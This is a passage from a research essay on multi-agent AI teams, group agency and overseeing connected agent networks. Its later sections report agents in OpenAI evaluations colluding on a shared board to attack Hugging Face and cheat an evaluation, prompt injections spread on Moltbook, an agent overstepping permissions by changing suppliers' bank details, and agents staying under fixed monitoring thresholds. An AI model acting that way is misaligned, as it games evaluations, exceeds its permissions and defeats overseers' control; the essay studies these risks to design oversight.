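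Both studies relied mainly on models from 2025, and the newer evidence is less complete. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and larger teams used more. Token use doesn't show which teams built better applications.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and clear results, but have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. This is evidence against a patchwork AGI without an orchestrator, at least with the models of August 2026. Kim and colleagues' teams of equals did about as well as their orchestrated teams, but the agents in the teams of equals had a short task and a common goal.

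### Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest successes have involved far more agents and tokens than these experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of agents rewrote a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They took 11 days and wrote about six billion tokens, over a million times the number allowed for one attempt in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

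The goal came from a person, Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who wanted to see how far the company's AI, Claude, could get with the theorem. Anthropic says people's mathematical input during the run consisted of occasional high-level instructions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon.

The agents did most of the splitting on Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. The platform kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement further, and agents used the graph to find unproved statements that were ready to work on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group, says people and agents can work on the platform in parallel. The shared graph resembles a blackboard, since agents chose their next job based on what others had posted there.

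Earlier attempts without Prove2Me had failed. The agents had some success at first but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. This is some evidence for Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that better coordination could suddenly make a group much more capable when its members already have the skills. The comparison was not controlled, however, and the later attempt could reuse some of the earlier work, which made up about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof.

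Lean was just as important, because it was close to the perfect checker assumed in the earlier calculation. The finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the agents had had a 99.99 percent chance of getting each one right and nobody had checked, the chance that all of them were right would have been about 5 percent. With Lean, an agent could learn that a proof had failed and try again before others relied on it.

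In November the company repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

People still divided some of the work in advance. They gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones. They also supplied definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved. They appointed one agent as leader and told it to divide the work among the other 999. The agents used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. Because the agents ran on a newer model and had a head start, the saving can't be credited to the larger team.

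A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to about 3.3 years of work for one agent. No member could have finished in the same time, so in that practical sense the team did what no member could. To finish eventually, one agent would need the same database, checker and total computation, and it might still lose track of the project, as the early teams did.

Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that a similar project at Tsinghua University went 4.2 times faster when independent tasks ran at the same time instead of one by one. The longest chain of dependent results was 458 levels deep, which limits how much time extra agents can save.

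### The classification of finite simple groups

The Tsinghua team was working towards an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in more than 500 articles, totalling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company produced the first complete computer-checked version in 24 days. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which wrote most of some 43 million lines of Lean.

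Axiom chose the goal and supplied the first division of the work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues gave the agents a blueprint at the start, with 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, Axiom's AI system broke the work down further into about 380 small tasks. The project page lists 31 human contributors, so people seem to have been more closely involved than in the Fermat runs.

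Besides translating a known proof, the project found 34 places where the published argument needed a noteworthy change. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where, according to Huxiu, a key claim fails for one group. The repair required a new theorem. Huxiu credits the AI with proving it, but also reports that two group theorists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, collaborated on the repair, which built on Solomon's work from 1976. People and agents therefore produced the new theorem together, and it's hard to say how much the teamwork between agents contributed.

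Both proofs suited teams unusually well because mathematicians had spent decades dividing them into lemmas, and Lean could check each lemma separately. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's proof but a great deal about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

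Teams have also succeeded outside mathematics. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. They wrote 100,000 lines for $20,000 with no active human help, and their compiler could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. They had no published proof to follow, but compilers have a well-known structure, and anyone can check whether Linux compiles.

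The agents in the Fermat and compiler projects were copies of general-purpose models. Their success is good evidence that teams of broad agents can finish work too large for one agent in the time available, but it provides almost no evidence about whether narrow agents could do the same. The Fermat agents could decide much of how they worked, including how to split statements, what to prove next and when to drop an approach that failed. They could not choose the result, because a separate program checked that the theorem they had proved was the one Peng had asked for.

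## Whether a network of agents can have goals of its own

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem worked towards a result that a person had chosen. For a network to have a goal of its own, the goal would have to belong to the group and not just summarize what its members want. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explained how this could happen in *Group Agency* (2011), a book about courts, committees and companies. They count a group as an agent if it has beliefs about its surroundings, goals for them, and the ability to act on both.

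### Three voters

Suppose a company will buy a replacement part only if it fits the machine (*p*) and is within budget (*q*). Three purchasing agents vote on *p*, on *q*, and on whether both are true.

| | Fits (*p*) | Within budget (*q*) | Both (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most agents hold that the part fits, most hold that it is within budget, and most deny that both are true. These majority views are inconsistent even though each agent's own views are consistent. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group views on linked questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of individual views, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

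The group can avoid the problem by giving up the last condition. It could vote only on *p* and *q* and deduce the third answer from the results. It would then buy the part, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the company adds a third requirement, such as delivery by Friday, and each agent doubts that a different one is met, all three requirements pass by two votes to one. The group then buys a part that every member would have rejected.

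Suppose that in a second group, agent 1 again answers yes to everything, but agents 2 and 3 now think that the part doesn't fit and costs too much. The vote on "both" is still one to two, but this group rejects the purchase. The group's view on "both" therefore depends on the rule and the members' views on *p* and *q*, and can't be worked out from their views on "both" alone. This is weak emergence and isn't mysterious, but anyone who predicted the group's purchases by polling its members on each purchase would get some of them wrong.

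### What a network would need

A network of AI agents would need more than a single odd vote to hold attitudes in List and Pettit's sense. It would first need a shared memory. If the group decides in March that a part fits, and in April someone proposes returning it because it doesn't, the March decision has to be on record. The network would also need a way to settle conflicts between its decisions and a means of acting on the outcome, such as an account that can place orders.

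MCP and A2A give a network the means to act, but not a common record or a way to settle disputes. The platform behind the first Fermat proof came closer to meeting all three requirements, because it kept a common record of what was proved and a proof checker rejected whatever failed. An orchestrator can meet all three, but if one agent keeps the record, settles the disputes and places the order, the group's attitudes may just be that agent's attitudes.

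A network that meets these requirements can have group attitudes. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular network has a goal, and researchers have proposed several relevant tests.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe, since the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

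Their main example is a mouse that stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter makes the ice so bad that the mouse reaches the intended square only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice should set off to the left in order to slide right. A mouse that keeps heading right was following a habit. The experimenter can also move the cheese. By seeing which changes alter the mouse's decisions, the method identifies the goal as well as the agent, so in principle it could find a goal that no designer had specified.

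The system must be able to learn about the change, so whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. The opening section's thermostat with swapped wires would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way, because these systems stop learning when training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Language models are a less clear case because they can adapt to an error message without retraining.

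Miehling and colleagues based their definition of agency on this test, but applying it to a network takes care. Suppose one agent forecasts a shop's sales, another books lorries and a third sets prices, and lorries begin to arrive a day late. If the shelves stay full, the network has passed the test, but the booking agent may have read the delivery log and booked earlier, in which case the agency is in that one component. An experimenter could check by repeating the test with each agent in turn fixed in its old behaviour. If the shelves stay full only when all three are free to adjust, the adaptation belongs to the network, although the shop's owner still chose the goal.

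### Where a network would keep its model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its surroundings work. Their proof covers a world with a finite number of states, where *P* is the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of reaching any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who can observe only the agent's choices can then work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

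|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the probability *P* is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90 percent as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.03 for goals with 501.

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, it could aim for a sticky door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or more than 30 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and an observer can find the door's actual probability of opening by varying the threshold. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

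The theorem defines an agent as anything that turns a history and a goal into an action, so it also applies to a network that is competent enough as a whole. It doesn't specify where in the network the world model is. In most tool-calling systems, the obvious place is the language model. The world model could also be spread across several agents, with one agent's choices reflecting how roads behave and another's reflecting how customers behave.

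A second theorem in the paper shows that agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action need no such model, and that nobody can extract one from their choices. If a network of these short-sighted agents reliably achieved long sequences of goals, the network would have to contain a model that none of the agents needed. That would be strong evidence of general ability arising from connection. Nobody seems to have built such a network. If someone did, the first place to look for the model would be the part that passes goals and results between the agents.

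Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state of its world. The title of a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), indicates that this assumption can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues prove that the model exists but caution that they have not proved that the agent plans with it. A more basic limit for the question of goals is that, in the theorem, someone else supplies the goal. The result concerns what a system needs to pursue goals well, and a system that met every condition might never have a goal of its own.

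### Riedl's guessing game

A different approach is to look for coordination that can't be found by studying the members one at a time, which information theorists call synergy. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Someone who knows the position of only one switch can do no better than guess whether the light is on, but someone who knows both can be certain.

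Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured synergy in groups of ten agents that played a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and did not know the group's size or one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

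Agents do badly in this game when they all reason the same way. Suppose the target is 50 and all ten agents guess 8, for a total of 80. Told that this is too high, they each subtract 5, and the total drops to 30. They then each add 5 and are back at 80. They would reach 50 if six agents subtracted 5 and four kept their guesses, but nobody can assign those roles.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with the sum of its members:

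*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

Here *V*ₜ is how far the total is from the target in round *t*, *X*ₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share, and *I* is the measure of shared information that Tran and Kiela used. If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and values. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. Synergy was above zero in all three conditions. Agents with personas settled into more distinct roles, and the extra instruction made their roles more distinct still. The behaviour of three agents taken together helped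 to predict the group's future error only in the third condition. Riedl interprets this as a shift from a collection of individuals to a group aligned on its goal.

The evidence for this interpretation is fragile. On the measure above, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups gave a statistically significant result, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance, so the case for synergy depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Analysing three agents together added almost nothing to analysing the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and synergy predicted success only in groups whose members also shared a good deal of information. Four other models gave broadly similar results, except that the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, mostly failed to stop oscillating.

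*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that collective behaviour should count as emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This requirement would usefully constrain claims about teams, but it would not identify goals. Riedl notes that synergy also occurs in very simple systems, such as models of contagion. In the guessing game, the rules set the goal and one sentence in the prompt produced most of the alignment.

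### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened in January 2026. Within days, screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness made international news, and a cryptocurrency linked to the site rose 1,800 percent. Meta bought the forum on 10 March.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found signs that people were behind much of the most striking material on Moltbook. The site would be better evidence than any laboratory game if its agents had developed common aims without human help. The study used the timing of posts to detect human involvement. An agent left to run on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and an owner who keeps stepping in should disrupt that pattern. Overall, 36.9 percent of accounts had irregular timing, but they made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after the site came back from a shutdown,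 as one would expect if people were restarting their agents by hand. The posts about consciousness came from agents with clear signs of human involvement.

Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent that responds to events could also post irregularly. Other studies couldn't settle the matter either. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes, which is hard to explain without automation. But the study did not check that every account was an AI. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes a modest daytime rise in activity that probably reflects when human operators start their agents.

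Even the automated posts were often less spontaneous than they looked. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces instructions that told an agent to fetch the 25 newest posts, find three that interested it, comment, upvote what it liked and follow the accounts it had upvoted several times. Following these instructions will make an agent appear interested in other agents.

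According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, autonomous agents also almost never reciprocated when another agent commented on their posts, and their rate of reciprocation was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first three and a half days, found that a few accounts did much of the posting and that short chains of contacts linked most of the others. Human networks share these features with many networks that involve no social life. Agents that rarely respond to one another are unlikely to be settling conflicts and acting on the results as a group, so Moltbook is a poor candidate for a group agent. It does show that agents can pick up hostile instructions from one another's posts. The archive contains 9,247 posts with prompt injections, which are text written to make an agent that reads it follow someone else's instructions.

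### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI built a more controlled population, a simulated town described in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). The town runs continuously for days or weeks, with real weather and news, and each agent has more than 120 tools. The agents can talk, work, vote and make laws. They have memories, make decisions collectively and can carry those decisions out, so the town meets all three requirements of List and Pettit's theory.

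In the first season, five towns of ten agents ran for 15 days. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that the town running on Grok lost all its agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, with little violence. The Gemini town kept all ten, but its agents fought and destroyed property towards the end. A town of mixed models kept three. The choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal, though with one town per model it's hard to separate its effect from luck.

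The second season had eight towns and 80 agents, and Robert Booth reported its findings in the Guardian on 15 September 2026. The agents had begun to use expressions that nobody had taught them, such as "the ledger remembers", which came to mean that past actions would count against you. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), agents used that phrase more than 5,000 times, and those in the mixed town used "cold read", meaning a check by someone with no stake in the result, 1,472 times. In the first days, human reviewers reportedly could not follow about 55 percent of messages between Gemini agents, but they could follow most of those between Qwen or Mistral agents.

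Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical of the headlines. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how conventions form, was more careful. In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), he points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole language or deliberately hid anything, and that Emergence ran each town only once. By September the company had not yet released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not check the analysis.

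Some of the obscurity may have come from the individual models rather than the group. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences and several grammatical constructions that people find hard to process. A fair test would compare the towns' messages with what the same models write alone.

Other experiments make the basic finding more believable. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency with tight limits on communication. When they could discuss each attempt afterwards, the more capable models created new languages with their own rules, which newly added agents could learn. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a simulated world of 50 agents ten times to avoid relying on a single run. At set points, the researchers copy each agent with its memory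 and question the copy outside the world, so the questions don't affect what happens inside.

### How roles form

The towns' shared phrases made agents more alike. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, September 2026) presents a theoretical model of how a population could instead become more varied. Agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go first or defer. Each loses 1 if both go and gets 3 if both defer. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Always deferring is unstable, because an agent that expects its partner to defer can get 6 by going. Without any way to tell who should go, the stable outcome is for both to choose at random, which gives each an average of 2.5.

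The agents can do better on average by reading each other's reputations. Each carries a summary of its past choices, and the one that appears more used to going first goes first. This strengthens its reputation and makes it more likely to go first next time. Whether this feedback creates lasting roles depends on the product of four factors: how long reputations last, how well agents can read them, how faithfully the platform transmits them, and how strong the social rule is. Small differences between agents grow if the product is above one and die out if it is below one. As a rough illustration, after ten rounds, a difference that shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round is down to about a tenth of its original size, while one that grows by a factor of 1.2 each round is about six times its original size.

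When there are several kinds of situation, roles can appear one after another or in a sudden avalanche. Puelma Touzel derives a warning sign for this, a pattern in how agents' reputations vary together before any roles have formed. Puelma Touzel presents the model as a mechanism for the patchwork AGI hypothesis and argues that a platform's operator could delay or prevent the change by altering what agents can learn about each other.

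This theory has been simulated with up to a few thousand simple agents, but nobody has yet tested it on a population of language models. It assumes that agents seek a payoff defined by the modeller. It is relevant to the question of goals because it shows that a stable division of labour can arise, and raise the average income, without any agent or group aiming for one. The division need not benefit everyone, since an agent that always ends up deferring gets only 2 per meeting, less than it would get by choosing at random.

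### Conventions and goals

Shared phrases, roles and runaway imitation can all look purposeful from a distance, but they respond to changed circumstances differently from a group pursuing a goal. A population that drives on the left will go on doing so after someone shows that the right would be slightly safer, because each driver has to match the others. The convention preserves the behaviour even when the result gets worse, whereas a group pursuing safety would change sides. Cascades, in which each agent's action sets off the next, need not preserve either a behaviour or a result. If a moderator deletes a false rumour that is spreading through a forum, the cascade will generally not adjust to keep it spreading.

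Groups of agents can have biases that their members lack. In a 2025 study by Baronchelli and colleagues, language models met in pairs and tried to settle on the same name for something. The population sometimes developed a strong preference for one name even when individual agents had none. In later work, the group's size could strengthen or even reverse such a bias. The bias is a real property of the group that testing each agent alone would miss, but a preference for a name still falls short of a goal.

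The closest case to a group goal comes from OpenAI's own evaluations in 2026, described in Baronchelli's summary of an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood. Agents that were supposed to be working on their own tasks found a shared message board. They developed rules for claiming resources and leaving messages, and began to sign their posts cryptographically when some agents impersonated others. One of the projects they organised there was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the hope of cheating an evaluation. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and outside their task, but joined anyway because helping the group seemed useful.

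This resembles the purchase that every member would have rejected, because some agents worked toward an outcome they had judged wrong. The agents shared a memory through the board, settled some conflicts by the rules, and acted. But other agents evidently did favour the attack, so the goal may have been theirs, and they may have recruited the rest. To show that it had become the group's goal, we would want to know whether the project would have continued after those agents left.

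### Where the goals come from

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues list emergent agency among seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous. They worry about new abilities as well as new goals. Developers may consider a system safe because it works in a narrow field or can't plan far ahead, but a combination of such systems might overcome both limits. Miehling and colleagues likewise argue that people who study models one at a time will underestimate the risks.

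Sceptics can answer that every goal seen so far has an ordinary source. Moltbook's agents had instructions to socialise, and people were behind its most quoted posts. Each agent in the simulated towns started with a profile and goals of its own. Riedl's groups became aligned when a prompt told their members to think about each other. The attack on Hugging Face was a way to raise a score on an evaluation that people had set. The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further and denies that AI is becoming an individual intelligence. *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (Farrell, 2026) describes it as a condensed form of human culture that can act out its own stories. On that view, agents that talk about their awakening on a forum are acting out a story that people wrote long ago.

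The sceptics are right about where these goals came from, which is strong evidence against the idea that connection alone produced them. It is weaker evidence that a group can't have goals. A company's aims come from its founders, but it may go on pursuing them after the founders have left, even if most of its staff would prefer something else. To pass Kenton and colleagues' test, a system only has to adapt in pursuit of a goal, even if it didn't invent that goal.

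Where a group's goal came from is a separate question from what sustains it now, and researchers have mostly studied the goal's origin. Existing tools nearly allow an experiment on what sustains it. Researchers could question copies of the agents in private to find out what each one favours, replace the members one by one, and block the group's usual route to the result it had been producing. If the new members found another route to that result, though none of them favoured it when asked alone, the goal would belong to the group in List and Pettit's sense, regardless of who first wrote it into a prompt.

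## Oversight of connected tools and agents

In a laboratory, researchers can replace the members of a network one by one, but a business needs its network to keep working. People who oversee connected systems therefore mostly test the parts beforehand and watch the whole while it runs. How much they can learn depends on whether they oversee a language model, the controller that chooses actions, a finished product, or an open network of many companies' products.

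*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that rushes to launch an AI purchasing agent and lets it use an existing software account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competing quotes, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data.

A software company could build a similar agent for a factory, using another developer's language model. The agent could use tools to check the factory's stock, search catalogues and make payments, and it could hire other companies' agents to inspect parts and arrange freight.

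### The model

Before release, the model's developer can run thousands of simulated purchases to measure how often the model misreads a part number, goes over budget or obeys an instruction planted in a catalogue. Rare errors are harder to rule out. If the model makes no errors of some kind in 3,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. But agents that use the model for 10,000 purchases a day could still make ten such errors daily.

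The developer also can't test the model with every tool that customers might connect to it. A model that sometimes misreads prices does little harm if it can only search a catalogue, but it could waste a lot of money if it can also buy things. Baronchelli's experiments on group biases showed that testing one copy doesn't reveal what happens when many interact.

### The controller

The language model makes most of the choices in the factory's agent, but other software influences them. The host determines which tools to offer and when to ask a person for approval, and a search service may compile the list of freight companies. An overseer can record the options, choice and result at each step. The record might show that the agent always hires the first company on the list.

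The overseer can also block the agent's usual route in a test copy of the system. If the regular supplier has no stock, the agent might ask the manager, buy from another approved supplier or buy from an unapproved one. The first two are useful persistence, while the third shows that the agent doesn't treat the approved list as a limit. This is the opening section's test for agency, but here the overseer also uses it to learn which limits the agent respects while pursuing its goal.

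These methods reveal little about the agents it hires, since A2A doesn't give the factory access to their plans or tools.

Asking a person to approve each step takes time and can lead to careless approvals. If the agent makes 200 requests a day and each takes 30 seconds to check properly, the checks take an hour and forty minutes a day. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in *Back to the Future* that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. Approval probably works better for a few consequential actions, such as paying a new supplier, than for every search of a catalogue.

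### The assembled product

A system can be unsafe even if each of its components is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this for a formal model in which a combination of capabilities can produce a new one. Two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone.

Suppose the inspection agent can add suppliers to the factory's approved list, and the purchasing agent can pay anyone on that list. Neither agent can do both alone, but together they can pay a supplier that no person has checked. Accountants have long separated these duties between employees to prevent such payments, but the separation gives little protection if each employee always does what the other asks.

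The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. The paper also found that 42.6 percent of real runs with several tools included a step that depended on two or more things at once, which a diagram linking tools in pairs can't represent. Most of these steps were presumably harmless, but they show why checking each pair of tools isn't enough. A product with 20 tools has 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

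Software can do some of this checking. The paper gives an efficient method for listing every capability that an agent can safely acquire from a given starting point, though someone must first describe the capabilities and the forbidden goals. *AgentFlow* (2026) examines an agent program's code before it runs and maps which agents can reach which tools. The map includes every path the code allows, even those the program would never take, so it can raise false alarms. AgentFlow covers only Python programs built with one of five frameworks.

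The software company should also test the finished product with simulated money and suppliers. This is the best way to find problems caused by the product's particular combination of tools, but the results can go out of date quickly. A tool's owner may change what the tool does, or the purchasing agent may hire a freight agent that didn't exist during the test.

### The open network

A freight agent may hire a customs agent, which may hire a translator, and no single company can test the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a patchwork AGI could form in such a network, and they propose four layers of protection for markets where agents trade with one another.

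**Market design** sets the rules of trade. Agents would work in a market connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and might have to deposit money before taking on risky work. The freight agent could put down $1,000 and lose it if a checker found it had acted negligently. If transactions between agents suddenly surged, automatic brakes would slow or pause the market.

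**Baseline agent safety** covers what each agent must do before it can join the network. It has to resist malicious inputs and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping an agent also means finding the work it has passed on to others. Otherwise, if the factory switched off its purchasing agent, other agents could still complete its orders.

**Monitoring and oversight** adds live tracking of the market, independent human overseers who can intervene, deliberate attempts to find weaknesses, and tools for reconstructing what went wrong. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some alarm thresholds secret and change them over time, because agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold.

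Regulation provides what the market can't enforce on its own, including legal liability, compulsory standards, insurance, limits on how much power one group of agents can acquire, and cooperation between countries.

The case for several layers depends on their failing for different reasons. If each of the four layers independently misses 20 percent of dangerous events, only one in 625 (0.2⁴) will get past all four. But if they all rely on the same incomplete record of transactions, an event missing from that record could get past every layer. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated, but nobody has measured whether they would be.

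The proposal also needs someone to run the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful company, or the agents themselves, might gain control of whatever enforces the rules. They also expect safety checks to make agents slower and more expensive, so careful firms could lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay more for certified agents. They describe many of their measures as still undeveloped, and today's networks are far from this design. Any company can put an MCP server or an A2A agent on its website, and there is no point of entry to a market where it could be inspected.

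### Detecting a general system in the network

Tomašev and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence that a general system is forming. The first is what groups of agents can do, which overseers would track by recording the hardest tasks that any coalition completes and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. The second is the structure of the network, since a stable cluster of agents in constant contact might be turning into what they call an "intelligence core".

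To look for clusters, an overseer can draw a graph in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two that exchange messages. In a group of *k* agents with *e* lines between them, the density is the share of possible lines that exist:

density = 2*e* / (*k*(*k* − 1))

Four agents can have at most six lines. The following four groups are invented, and each has kept the same lines for months.

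| Group | Lines | Density | Messages a day | New kinds of task this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing, design, legal and freight agents | 5 | 0.83 | 100 | 4 |
| An exchange-rate service and three shops' agents | 3 | 0.50 | 600 | 0 |
| Payment, fraud-checking, tax and accounting services | 6 | 1.00 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Three research agents and a shared message board | 3 | 0.50 | 600 | 5 |

An alarm that goes off when a group sends more than 500 messages a day would flag the exchange-rate service, which is busy only because three shops repeatedly request the same few numbers, and would miss the purchasing group. An alarm set at a density of 0.8 would fix both mistakes but still flag the payment services, which all contact each other at every sale and have done the same job for years.

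Neither alarm can distinguish the research agents from the exchange-rate group, because their graphs are identical. The research agents never contact each other directly. They leave results on a blackboard, as Hearsay-II's knowledge sources did, and in the graph a blackboard can look just like a popular lookup service. To tell the groups apart, an overseer would have to know what the messages contain or what each group has achieved.

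The last column does distinguish the groups, but it is by far the hardest to fill in. Someone has to judge whether a task is really new, and whether one member could have done it alone with the same tools and computing budget. The companies involved may also be unwilling to reveal their agents' work. Even the first column is hard to fill in, because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted under other names.

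False alarms would be a problem even for a good detector. If ten of a network's 10,000 stable clusters were developing general ability, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest would raise about 209 alarms, of which nine would be real. That might be manageable if each alarm only led to a closer look, but automatically shutting down every flagged cluster would stop about 200 ordinary services.

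Nobody seems to have put this kind of monitoring into practice. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a detailed system for governing an economy of agents but admits that the system has no way to detect a forming AGI. It monitors individual agents and pairs, so it could miss a dangerous group whose members each pass inspection. Ruan, who works for a blockchain foundation, describes this gap in one design and did not survey others. *Institutional AI* (2026), another response to the patchwork problem, includes a "governance graph", but its nodes are penalties and other official states, such as "fined" or "suspended". The graph could help an overseer punish agents consistently, but it would not help the overseer find a dangerous group.

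Ruan suggests an index that combines the density of clusters of capable agents, the range of problems they solve and how concentrated their resources are. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the results. The total is 0.25 for four agents with equal shares of computing power, and 0.52 if one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each. The index is still only a research plan, and nobody knows what score should cause concern.

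### Choices, memory, tools and money

The history of connected systems suggests monitoring the component that chooses the next action, since Hearsay-II did much worse without its scheduler. A new model or search service can also change what the factory's agent does, even if its tools stay the same, so either is a good reason to test the product again.

Memory that lasts beyond one task also deserves attention, because a system has to store a goal somewhere to keep pursuing it. BB1 kept its changing goals on a control blackboard, where its programmers could read them. The purchasing agent might keep notes about suppliers. It might also share a message board with other agents, like the one that agents in OpenAI's evaluations used to organise an attack. People can read such stores, restrict who writes to them and delete old entries. They have no comparable way to inspect a goal that exists only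 inside a language model.

People added components to the older systems by hand, which was slow but meant that somebody knew about each new ability. An agent that can search for tools while it works might add one in seconds. The factory could let the agent search freely but require a person to approve any tool that writes data, signs contracts or makes payments.

Access to money matters for a similar reason, since an agent that can pay can hire whatever ability it lacks. The blackboard and knowledge-sharing projects offer little evidence on spending because their programs had no budgets. But a daily limit of $5,000 caps the direct loss from an error even if no one understands the agent's reasons, as long as the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't change it.

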